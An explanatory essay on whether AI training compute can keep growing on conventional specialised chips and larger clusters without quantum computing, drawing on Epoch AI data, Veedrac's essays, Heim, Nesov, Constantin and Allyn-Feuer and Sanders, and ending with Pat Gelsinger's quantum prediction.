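# Can specialised chips and larger clusters carry AI compute growth far enough without quantum computing?

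## What AI training compute is and what has made it grow

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values. To train a language model, the developer has it predict the next word in a stretch of text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. "Compute" is the amount of arithmetic this takes, nearly all of it multiplication and addition.

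Developers have found that more compute and data fairly reliably produce a better model, so they buy as much compute as they can. The compute used to train frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, last updated in November 2026. Chips improve much more slowly, so developers have made up the difference by connecting more of them and running them for longer. People disagree about how long this can continue. Some expect conventional chips, increasingly specialised for AI and used in ever larger numbers, to carry the growth as far as needed. Others expect it to stall without a new kind of machine, and usually suggest the quantum computer.

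### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication of two numbers. ("Floating-point" refers to a way of storing numbers much like scientific notation, with a fixed count of digits and a movable point.) FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, so it measures the speed of a machine. Training compute is a total: all the FLOP that went into training a given model. It follows from four quantities:

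training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

The third term is there because no chip runs at its advertised speed for months. Chips wait for data from their own memory and for results from other chips, and occasionally one breaks and the run has to restart from a saved copy.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, has a combined peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If it achieves 35% of that, it sustains 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

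Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 chips for 102 days. That would cost $490 million at roughly $2 per chip-hour and use 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Epoch put the total compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies that each chip averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. These estimates rely on public statements from xAI that were often vague.

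Most developers of leading models now publish less than xAI did, and the available compute figures are largely estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's database, describes the estimation methods. The preferred one is to count operations from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure that Epoch AI lists. Where the design is secret but the hardware is known, the four-term product above gives an estimate. Where both are secret, Epoch can estimate compute from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models of known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

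The database labels each entry by how uncertain its estimate is. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. When compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth and a factor of 10 about seventeen, so the estimates are good enough for a question about decades.

Epoch AI's training compute figures do not adjust for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though it is much less demanding. The figures also cover only the final training run, leaving out the experiments that led up to it, which can cost more than the run itself. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A smaller training run is therefore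 weak evidence that a company is short of chips.

### The trend and the largest known run

At fivefold growth a year, training compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year. Its estimates for other groups of models are slightly lower: 4.2-fold a year since 2018 for models that were among the ten largest at release, and 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for all models it counts as notable. Small differences in the annual rate compound, so ten years of growth would multiply compute by about a million at the fourfold rate and about sixty million at the sixfold rate.

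The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI left out two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because most of their compute went into simulating games and including them would have changed the overall trend. It also found that growth had been faster before training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP. Its tentative explanation was that developers had been scaling up small clusters until then, and needed large dedicated ones to go further.

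The largest training run with a public estimate is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Bhatia's (2026) New York Times article, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018, GPT-2 about 5 × 10^21 a year later, GPT-3.5 about 2.6 × 10^24 in 2022, and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023. GPT-6 Astra took more than fifty million times as much compute as GPT-1.

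The record for the largest training run, however, has grown more slowly than the fivefold trend. It rose by a factor of 45 in the three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra, or about threefold a year. It has only doubled since early 2025, when xAI's Grok-3 reached 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. Growth at the very top may have slowed, or the larger runs may be missing from the data. About half of Epoch's notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The top seven entries all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, with none from Anthropic, whose models rank with the best. It is therefore safer to read 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP as a lower bound on the largest run than as its size, and to treat the fivefold trend as somewhat less certain for the last two years.

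### Where the growth came from

Training compute is a product, so its growth rate is the product of its terms' growth rates. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each term for 63 frontier models since 2018. Each term's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the terms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | about 40% |
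| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| More FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly, because different models are missing different data. The share of peak performance achieved may also have risen by perhaps 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable data, so Epoch left it out. The number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth among the five largest models at any time, a larger share than among the ten largest.

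Better chips supplied roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute. At 1.41-fold a year, improvements in chip performance alone would take more than four and a half years to deliver the fivefold gain that the whole trend delivers in one. The rest of the growth came from using more chips, known as scaling out, and from longer training runs.

Training clusters are still growing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. (At the speed and utilisation of the worked example, 100,000 chips would need about 155 days for a run of that size.) Huang, who heads Nvidia, spoke of plans to bring 400,000 online next. There is less room to lengthen runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around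 2027.

The chip term is an imperfect measure of hardware progress because it mixes several things. When developers switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the same chip performs more FLOP/s, and Epoch's method records the switch as better hardware. The effect is large. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credited lower precision with an eightfold saving in electricity over the ten years to 2025, compared with a twelvefold saving from more efficient hardware. Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that AI chip performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

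Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to the same source, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, close to the annual growth in compute.

### Accelerators, Moore's law and qubits

A general-purpose processor, such as a laptop's CPU, has to run many kinds of programs, which are full of branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result. Its designers therefore spend most of the chip's area on fetching and decoding instructions, predicting branches and keeping recent data close by, which leaves a small part for arithmetic. Training a neural network needs little of that extra circuitry because it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices) in an order the programmer knows in advance. An accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU, is less suited to general computing, but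 it gives far more of its area to multiply-and-add circuits and uses one instruction to run a whole block of them. It also saves energy by reusing data, since moving a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes about 2n³ operations on only 2n² numbers, so each number fetched from memory can be used in n multiplications. Designers also use numbers with fewer digits, because neural networks mostly tolerate the rounding. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so halving the digits fits up to four times as many multipliers into the same space.

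Moore's law is an observation about chip manufacturing, not a law of nature. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The law describes transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, not speed, energy use or the size of data centres. People came to use the name more broadly because, until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also switched faster and used proportionately less power. Then voltages stopped falling in step with transistor size and clock speeds stalled, while density kept rising. A doubling every two years is 1.41-fold a year, which matches Epoch's figure for growth in FLOP/s per chip, but the match is partly luck because the chip figure also reflects shorter number formats and designs that devote more of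 their area to arithmetic. If Moore's law stopped tomorrow, growth in AI training compute would slow but be far from over, because density is only one contributor to FLOP/s per chip, which has supplied about a quarter of that growth.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a superposition, which is a combination of both. Each value has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of finding that value on measurement. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and an operation called a Hadamard gate gives 0 and 1 equal amplitudes of 1/√2. Measuring the qubit now would give either value with probability 1/2. Applying the gate again instead creates two routes to 1, with amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, and two routes to 0, whose amplitudes add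 up to 1. The qubit returns to 0 with certainty, whereas a second coin toss would be as random as the first. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference. A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, but a measurement returns only one string of n bits and the other amplitudes are lost. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once leaves this out. To gain anything, the programmer needs a sequence of operations that makes the wrong answers cancel, and researchers know such sequences only for particular problems. The best-known examples are factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Searching an unsorted list of N items gets a smaller, quadratic speedup, taking about √N steps instead of N. For all other problems, a quantum computer is slower and more error-prone than an ordinary chip.

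### Three separate questions

How much compute growth is enough depends on the goal. Suppose it is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Starting from 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, fivefold annual growth reaches 10^28 in about a year and a half and 10^35 in eleven and a half years. If 10^28 FLOP is enough, the physics of transistors in the 2030s matters little for reaching the goal. Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same result with less compute, so it shortens the time to any such target.

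The factors that multiply to give training compute on ordinary chips have different limits. Physics and the limits of specialisation cap each chip's FLOP/s, while money, electricity and factory output cap the number of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

To help in time, quantum computers would need an algorithm that speeds up AI training and a machine large and reliable enough to run it before ordinary chips have provided the needed compute. A shortage of ordinary chips would increase demand for the algorithm and the machine, but it would not create them.

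## The case that ordinary chips are enough

In 2019 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that Moore's law had ended. If he was right and ever larger clusters cost too much to build, AI developers will soon run out of ways to get more compute. In late 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac published a detailed reply, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*. Veedrac argued that transistors were still shrinking on schedule, that physics leaves far more room for improvement than people assume, that more spending can keep compute growing once shrinking stops, and that physics sets no practical limit on the size of an AI system. Veedrac later graded each of these claims in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

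### Smaller transistors and taller chips

Veedrac plotted the transistor density of leading chips over fifty years and found that it had doubled about every 2.5 years, with little deviation. Veedrac put the total gain at more than 30 million-fold, but fifty years of doubling at that rate gives only about a million-fold. The smaller figure fits the chips better. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had roughly 190 transistors per square millimetre, and Apple's M1, from 2020, had about 134 million, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

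Transistor density kept rising despite many warnings. In May 2000 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the industry's own roadmap listed problems with no known solutions, but engineers raised density about 300-fold over the next two decades. Veedrac took this as a reason to expect further increases by default, though not as proof. Clock speeds also rose for decades before they stalled, so a trend that depends on physical shrinking can end abruptly.

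Higher transistor density matters here only if it makes chips faster. An Nvidia graphics card from 2020 had 9.4 times as many transistors as one from 2011 and ran games 5.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, speed grew about three quarters as much as transistor count. Veedrac expected AI to do at least as well because its calculations are more regular than those of a game. Veedrac considered the record of AI chips themselves a poor guide because their recent gains came largely from a one-time transition from general-purpose to special-purpose hardware. This is a large concession, because if it is correct, chips will improve more slowly once the transition is over, and further gains will depend more on density.

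The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a forecast compiled by chip engineers, then projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028. Veedrac estimated that flat chips would by that time hold about 10^9 transistors per square millimetre, 20 times the roughly 5 × 10^7 in Nvidia's GPUs. Existing chips had already achieved part of that gain, since the M1 was 2.7 times as dense as the GPUs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the full 20-fold gain would cover less than two years of growth.

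The roadmap forecast that manufacturers would build upwards after 2028. Veedrac imagined a chip 30 millimetres square with 100 layers of circuitry, each 40 micrometres thick, for a total height of 4 millimetres. It would hold about 100 trillion transistors (900 mm² × 10^9 transistors per mm² × 100 layers), dozens of times as many as the largest chip then on sale, which Cerebras makes from a whole wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print chips. Stacking this many layers is not absurd, since Intel was already selling flash memory with 144.

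Flash memory is easier to stack than arithmetic circuits, though, because most of it sits idle at any moment, while layers of arithmetic circuits would all give off heat at once. Veedrac proposed running coolant through channels inside the chip. Jacob Cannell, a commenter who knows GPU design, replied that energy already limited GPUs more than transistor count did. Stacking also saves more space than money. The factory still has to make every layer, so a hundred layers would cost roughly as much as a hundred chips unless the process gets cheaper.

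Even the stacked chip would use about two billion atoms per transistor. A transistor at the 2028 density covers an area about 120 atoms by 120 atoms. If it were also only 120 atoms high, it would need about 20 million atoms, a hundred times fewer, even with a tenfold allowance for wiring and power. DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Veedrac claimed only that biology proves very small switches are possible, not that he knew how to build such a device. Multiplied together, the three gains (20 from shrinking, 100 from stacking and 100 from thinner layers) would give 200,000 times as many transistors as a 2021 GPU has in the same area.

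### Wiring up and paying for a giant machine

A large training run needs many chips to work as one machine, and Veedrac argued that the structure of neural networks makes this easier. Each layer of a network mainly needs the output of the layer before it, so engineers can place successive layers on neighbouring chips. Little data then has to travel between distant parts of the machine.

Tesla had just announced Dojo, a supercomputer of this kind. It had 25 chips on each tile and 120 tiles joined together, each able to send 9 terabytes a second through each of its four sides. If the tiles form a 12-by-10 grid, the shortest line that cuts the grid in half crosses ten links, so the halves can exchange 90 terabytes a second. GPT-3 has 96 layers, or roughly one per tile. Veedrac then imagined a model a thousand times larger on a machine with a hundred times as many tiles. Such a model might have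 only ten times as many layers, so each layer would occupy a compact block of about ten tiles. Optical links can cover longer distances. One product had a range of 2 kilometres and a delay of about 10 microseconds, which would add 10 milliseconds per pass through a network of 1,000 layers if it occurred once per layer.

Large runs also train many copies of a model at once on different text, and the copies have to average their corrections after every step. The layer-by-layer picture leaves out this traffic, but that probably doesn't invalidate it, because chips can average the corrections by passing running totals around a ring, which again needs only links between neighbours.

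Veedrac then estimated what $10 billion would buy. An advanced wafer cost about $20,000, so $2 billion would pay for 100,000 wafers, and the other $8 billion would cover memory, power supplies, networking and other costs. Each wafer would become one Cerebras-style device. Cerebras had discussed using a thousand such devices to train a model with 100 trillion parameters in a year, with nine tenths of the parameters set to zero to reduce computation. Veedrac's machine would have a hundred times as many devices.

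The essay gives enough figures to estimate the machine's training compute. Tesla's chip had a peak of 3.62 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 645 mm². At the same performance per area, a 46,225 mm² Cerebras device would reach 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and 100,000 of them would reach 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Running at 35% of peak for a hundred days, this 2021 technology would perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the largest training run with a public estimate.

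However, the assumed price is too low. The budget allows $100,000 per device, and Veedrac acknowledged that Cerebras charged far more, attributing this to low sales volumes. At the rental price that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, a run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $8 billion. A $10 billion machine that lasted four years could do fourteen such runs, at about $700 million each. Developers therefore pay roughly ten times as much as in the thought experiment, partly because rent also covers electricity, buildings and profits.

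The estimated factory time looks too short by a similar factor. Veedrac reckoned that a $12 billion factory could make the wafers in half a month. In 2020 TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, announced an Arizona plant at that price with a planned output of 20,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the wafers would take five months.

Veedrac also thought that chips could become much cheaper to make. The circuitry in a television screen costs far less per square millimetre than a processor, though it is much coarser. Nanoimprint lithography stamps a pattern into a soft layer instead of projecting it with light. It can match the detail of the best optical machines, but it is hard to run at high speed.

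### A computer the size of the moon

Veedrac concluded that the delay between a computer's parts would not be the obstacle until the computer was about the size of the moon. The benchmark was the brain, which achieves general intelligence even though a signal between neighbouring neurons takes about 1/200 of a second. Veedrac imagined two iPhones in space, each simulating one neuron and connected by a laser link. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in 1/200 of a second, a little less than the radius of the moon, so the phones could be that far apart before their delay exceeded the one between neighbouring neurons.

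This argument considers only delay and leaves out power, cooling and materials, any of which would stop the project much sooner. The comparison also favours the machine, because a person has decades to learn while a training run has to finish in months. If a model has 1,000 layers and each hop between layers takes 1/200 of a second, one pass forward and back takes ten seconds, and a million updates take nearly four months. That is slow but workable, and most hops would be far shorter in practice, so the argument still holds.

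Veedrac had not expected to be able to grade this part, but by the time of the review Elon Musk had posted a similar idea as an actual plan. *Pure insanity* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk told SpaceX investors that robots would staff factories on the moon and build satellites for AI computing there. An electromagnetic launcher would then throw the satellites off the surface. SpaceX would still ship the chips from Earth, so the plan might ease a shortage of power or building sites but not a shortage of chips.

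### How the argument held up

The claim about density held up worst. At the time of the review, the densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the five-year-old M1, whereas two doublings in that time would have made them four times as dense. The comparison is a little harsh, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and TSMC was already mass-producing a denser generation that had yet to reach customers. Veedrac noted that density has often lagged before a major new process. Even so, *The pace of progress, 4 years later* concedes that the evidence favours the people who think Moore's law is in trouble, and that Veedrac should have noticed how poorly on-chip memory was scaling down.

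The roadmap also delayed its forecast for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, and it now expects 7 nanometres in 2034. The people who compile it attribute the delay partly to easier ways of fitting more into the same space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Veedrac could not tell whether this meant that shrinking had levelled off or that engineers had less need to shrink because they kept finding easier gains.

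The claims about machine size and funding held up much better. Links between chips met or beat the essay's ambitious targets. Tesla's custom chip failed, and Veedrac regretted relying on it so heavily, but the rest of the industry has built ever larger machines along similar lines. Veedrac also affirmed, without elaborating, the claim that funding could grow and buy far more compute.

Veedrac had also expected a new kind of memory, such as one made of carbon nanotubes, to replace DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. There has since been little news of most of the candidates, while DRAM has improved slightly faster than Veedrac expected. The review's lesson is that the most boring solution to a problem is usually the likeliest, and that new nanotechnologies have a very bad record. This is a good lesson, but it also counts against much of the essay's factor of 200,000, most of which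 depends on devices that nobody has made.

Some claims were impossible to grade. Stacking a hundred layers of logic is still speculative. Canon has delivered its first nanoimprint machine, but that is little evidence about whether chips will become cheap. Veedrac also claimed that trends end suddenly when they meet a physical limit, and the evidence since then is mixed.

Veedrac's 2021 essay claimed that AI performance would follow transistor density. Accelerators improved so quickly that Veedrac could not discern density's contribution at all, partly because designers had filled the chips with systolic arrays, grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Chips got much better at AI while density barely increased. This weakens the essay's first premise but supports its conclusion, and it suggests that the "one-time transition" to special-purpose hardware could improve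 performance more than Veedrac thought in 2021.

### Where progress in hardware comes from

This result makes sense under a scheme that Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who studies compute and AI policy, published in 2021. His *Transformative AI and Compute* divides hardware progress into Moore's law, chip architecture and hardware paradigms. Moore's law supplies more transistors. Architecture is how designers use them, and a better architecture can raise performance much faster than the transistor count rises. A paradigm is the underlying technology, such as the vacuum tube or, for the last fifty years, the integrated circuit. Quantum and optical computing are candidates for the next one.

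An application-specific chip gives up even more flexibility than a GPU to do one job extremely well. Heim took up a distinction from the researchers Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. Uses with enough demand and a predictable workload are in a fast lane and get their own chips, while everything else is in a slow lane and has to wait for general-purpose processors to improve. Bitcoin mining is an extreme example because miners repeat one fixed function. Chips built for it are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose ones, so nobody can mine profitably without them.

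Heim put AI in the fast lane but thought it did not yet have an equivalent of the Bitcoin chip, because there was no single AI function to build into the hardware. If AI settled on one, he expected further gains of orders of magnitude. Heim disagreed with Veedrac, who thought that much of the benefit of specialisation had already been gained. Developments in the four years since then support Heim's view, but they do not show how much more specialisation can add.

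Heim also pointed out that hardware can get cheaper when it stops getting better, because manufacturers can spread the cost of research and factories over many more chips if designs change slowly. He cited a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI timelines, that compute per dollar might rise 144-fold in about twenty years. More efficient transistors contribute a factor of only 3, designs better suited to deep learning a factor of 6, and cheaper production a factor of 8. The forecast works out at 28% a year, well below the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

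According to Heim, a new paradigm takes over once it is more efficient and cheaper than the old one. Quantum computers would therefore have to beat specialised ordinary chips at the work AI developers need done.

### Why quantum computing got a parenthesis

In a parenthetical remark in 2021, Veedrac worried about quantum computers because they allow algorithms unlike anything in nature, some of which seemed relevant to search. Veedrac also cited Neven's law, a conjecture by Hartmut Neven of Google that quantum computers gain on ordinary ones at a doubly exponential rate. If the conjecture is right, new abilities might arrive with little warning.

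Jaime Sevilla, who went on to co-found Epoch AI, replied with three reasons to doubt that quantum computing would be a big deal for AI. Exponential speedups are very hard to achieve in practice. Quadratic speedups mostly disappear when the work is spread over many machines in parallel. At the rate of progress in 2021, useful quantum computers were a couple of decades away, barring a breakthrough, and a breakthrough would not change the first two points. Another reader asked whether investment might surge once error-corrected circuits worked. Sevilla answered that larger quantum chips need more steps for a single operation, so they also need more accurate parts, and that sudden jumps in technology are fairly rare.

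By the time of the review, Veedrac was less worried, mainly because of timing. Quantum computers had kept improving but were still some way from practical use, and Veedrac thought the later arrival dates had less and less bearing on how the future would go. This position is weaker than Sevilla's because it gives a reason to think quantum computers would come too late to matter, but no reason to think they would fail to help with AI.

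### Possible, built, and built in time

The claim that ordinary chips are enough could mean that physics allows large enough computers, that companies will build them, or that companies will build them soon enough. Veedrac argued mainly for the first. The case is good on transistors and wiring but weaker on energy, which Veedrac later regretted leaving out. The $10 billion machine would draw about 2 gigawatts, as much as the largest solar farms of 2021 could produce. A run of 10^35 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 12 million such machines, which would use as much power as roughly a seventh of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The most demanding targets would therefore require far less energy per operation as well as room for more transistors.

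Whether companies will build what physics allows depends on costs and returns, and a feasible technology can go unused for a long time if a more conventional one is cheaper. Companies have spent heavily, but mostly on more of what already works. Manufacturers put off shrinking wires when better packaging was easier, and they stacked more ordinary memory instead of switching to nanotubes.

Veedrac's essay put no dates on cheaper manufacturing or higher spending, and Veedrac told a reader in 2021 that the forecasts stopped following a strict timeline around the end of the decade. Others expect growth to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors could in theory scale compute by several more orders of magnitude, but larger projects take longer to finish, and uncertain returns will make investors move in smaller steps. *Slowdown After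 2028* forecasts that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029, repeating this decade's growth will take until around 2050. Such a slowdown would be a serious problem for a target of 10^35 FLOP but hardly for one of 10^28.

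## The case that ordinary chips will fall short

Among people who expect ordinary chips to fall short, some foresee a long slowdown that no new machine will end, while others expect quantum computers to take over. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, gave the most detailed account of the slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (May 2025). His argument requires only that investors stop multiplying their spending, so it doesn't depend on physics.

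### When spending stops multiplying

Nesov compared the largest machines available for training a single model, from the one that trained GPT-4 to one that a company might build in 2028. The training compute in the later rows is based on an assumed run of three and a half months at 40% of peak speed.

| Year | Chips | Peak FLOP/s | Cost | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 | 7 × 10^18 | | 2 × 10^25 |
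| 2024 | 100,000 Nvidia H100 | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |

The machines get about 3.55 times faster each year, mostly because more money is spent on them. Their cost rises 2.35-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rises only about 1.4-fold. Nesov considered $140 billion in 2028 "borderline plausible", but thought nobody would pay the $770 billion that the same pace would require in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement remains. The machines of 2028 would be about 2,000 times as fast as those of 2022, and at 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

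Developers already seem to be behind this schedule. GPT-6 Astra's run, the largest with a public estimate, used about a quarter of the compute in the 2026 row, though larger runs may be missing from the data.

Readers of *Slowdown After 2028* questioned its figure of 1.4-fold growth a year. One suggested that chips would get cheaper as Nvidia's large profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that even if 60% of a machine's cost were avoidable margin, removing it would shorten the twenty-two years by less than three. A reader who started from factory output instead of budgets estimated growth of about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov found that reasonable, because the largest companies' budgets would probably still grow slowly, and brought the date forward to about 2045. Another reader thought 1.4 was too high, because chip companies pay for research out of sales, so improvement might nearly stop if sales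 stopped growing. Nesov answered that 1.4 was only a historical trend to adjust from, and that the effects of this decade's spending on chip design had yet to appear.

The next 2,000-fold increase in compute would also improve models less than the last one, because developers are running out of text. Many large models now use only a small part of their parameters for each word. This saves compute, but such models need several times as much text for each parameter they use. Nesov estimated that training a model of this kind with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally take 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might reach that total by repeating 100 trillion tokens fourteen times, but the model would learn much less from the later repetitions.

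Nesov also doubted that reasoning training, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, could fill the gap. Some evidence in 2025 suggested that this training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The doubt now looks mistaken, since by late 2026 Nesov treated thorough reasoning training as a standard part of building a leading model.

The later forecast, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, is about model size and follows a similar pattern. Developers could build models with 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and Nesov expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before, so growth slows a lot but doesn't come close to stopping.

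The 2050 date depends on AI falling short of a transformative commercial success, which Nesov didn't particularly expect but couldn't confidently rule out.

### Limits inside the chip

Nesov assumed that chips would keep getting better value. Sarah Constantin questioned this in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), an essay in Asterisk magazine, and gave two independent reasons why transistors would stop shrinking around 2030. First, smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and once that energy is as small as that of the random motion caused by heat, they start to switch by themselves. One estimate put this limit at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres (the gate is the part that turns the current on and off). Second, factories print circuits with ultraviolet light, which cannot draw details much finer than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, the chair of the chip industry's roadmap, expected this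 method to reach its limits around 2029.

Constantin also listed ways to get more FLOP/s without smaller transistors. Stacking could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and special-purpose designs might bring a further gain of up to tenfold. Together they would give a factor of 100, which covers only about three years of growth at fivefold a year. Replacing the transistor with another kind of switch might bring a factor of 5 to 1,000, or nothing. Constantin discussed optical switches and memristors (components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them), but not quantum computers.

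Constantin was most pessimistic about memory. The peak speed at which a processor can fetch data from DRAM had risen 30-fold in twenty years, while peak FLOP/s had risen 90,000-fold. Constantin estimated that a typical six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data to and from memory. If developers would tolerate at most a doubling of that time, compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Constantin wrote that GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040.

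It arrived in 2025, and the largest known training run had grown 45-fold by September 2026. The calculation failed largely because it assumed, in a footnote, that a model would always process the same number of examples before each weight update. Developers can raise that number so that each weight they fetch serves more examples. They can also add chips, each with its own memory. Constantin did allow for such improvements, and thought that a tenfold easing of the memory problem would permit 100- to 1,000-fold growth by 2030.

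Constantin thought a stall in compute might lead to an "AI winter", a period of little progress or funding, but that AI progress might instead speed up through better algorithms and more specialised models.

### The cost of running an AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a much more demanding goal. By "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence), they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. They listed ten things that must happen for this to exist by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small number.

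Two of the ten steps concern hardware. They gave a 16% chance to one of these, that the cost of running an AI equivalent to a human worker falls below $25 an hour. They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient and energy-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of at most about 100 in fifteen years, which would leave an AGI that needs as much computation as a brain about a thousand times too expensive. But they were very unsure how much computation an AGI would need, and put 80% on a range from 10,000 times less than a brain to 10,000 times more. Most of the 16% therefore comes from the chance that AI needs far less computation than a brain.

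The other hardware step is for industry to build enough chip factories and power plants, which they gave a 46% chance. They thought this would be easy if the world's AGIs needed 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if the number were a billion.

The two hardware steps have a combined probability of about 7%. If both were certain, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 5%, so hardware accounts for much of the pessimism but far from all of it. The assumed hundredfold improvement in chips over fifteen years works out to 1.36-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. Epoch AI has measured an improvement of 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would give a factor of about 400 over fifteen years.

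Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were mainly concerned with the cost of running AI, while Nesov and Constantin wrote about training it. A developer trains a model once but pays for computation every hour the model works, so there could be enough compute to train the first AGI but too little to run a billion copies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took a firmer position on new kinds of computer, writing that transformative AGI by 2043 would "almost certainly be run on semiconductor transistors". They found no real successor to the silicon transistor, and Sanders had studied the possible ones, including quantum computing, for a doctorate at Stanford. Nesov's essay doesn't discuss new kinds of computer, and Constantin thought their contribution very uncertain.

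### Gelsinger's prediction

The best-known forecast that something will soon replace GPUs comes from Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel until December 2024. After its reporter Michael Acton had lunch with Gelsinger in late November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gelsinger was convinced GPUs "will start getting displaced by the end of the decade". The article noted that Jensen Huang of Nvidia expected quantum computing to take two decades to go mainstream, and added, "Gelsinger thinks two years." Zuhair reproduced the key passages in *“Quantum Computing Will Pop the AI Bubble,” Claims Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*. The only one that quotes Gelsinger directly is "we're heading into the most thrilling decade or two for technologists", while the GPU prediction is the newspaper's paraphrase.

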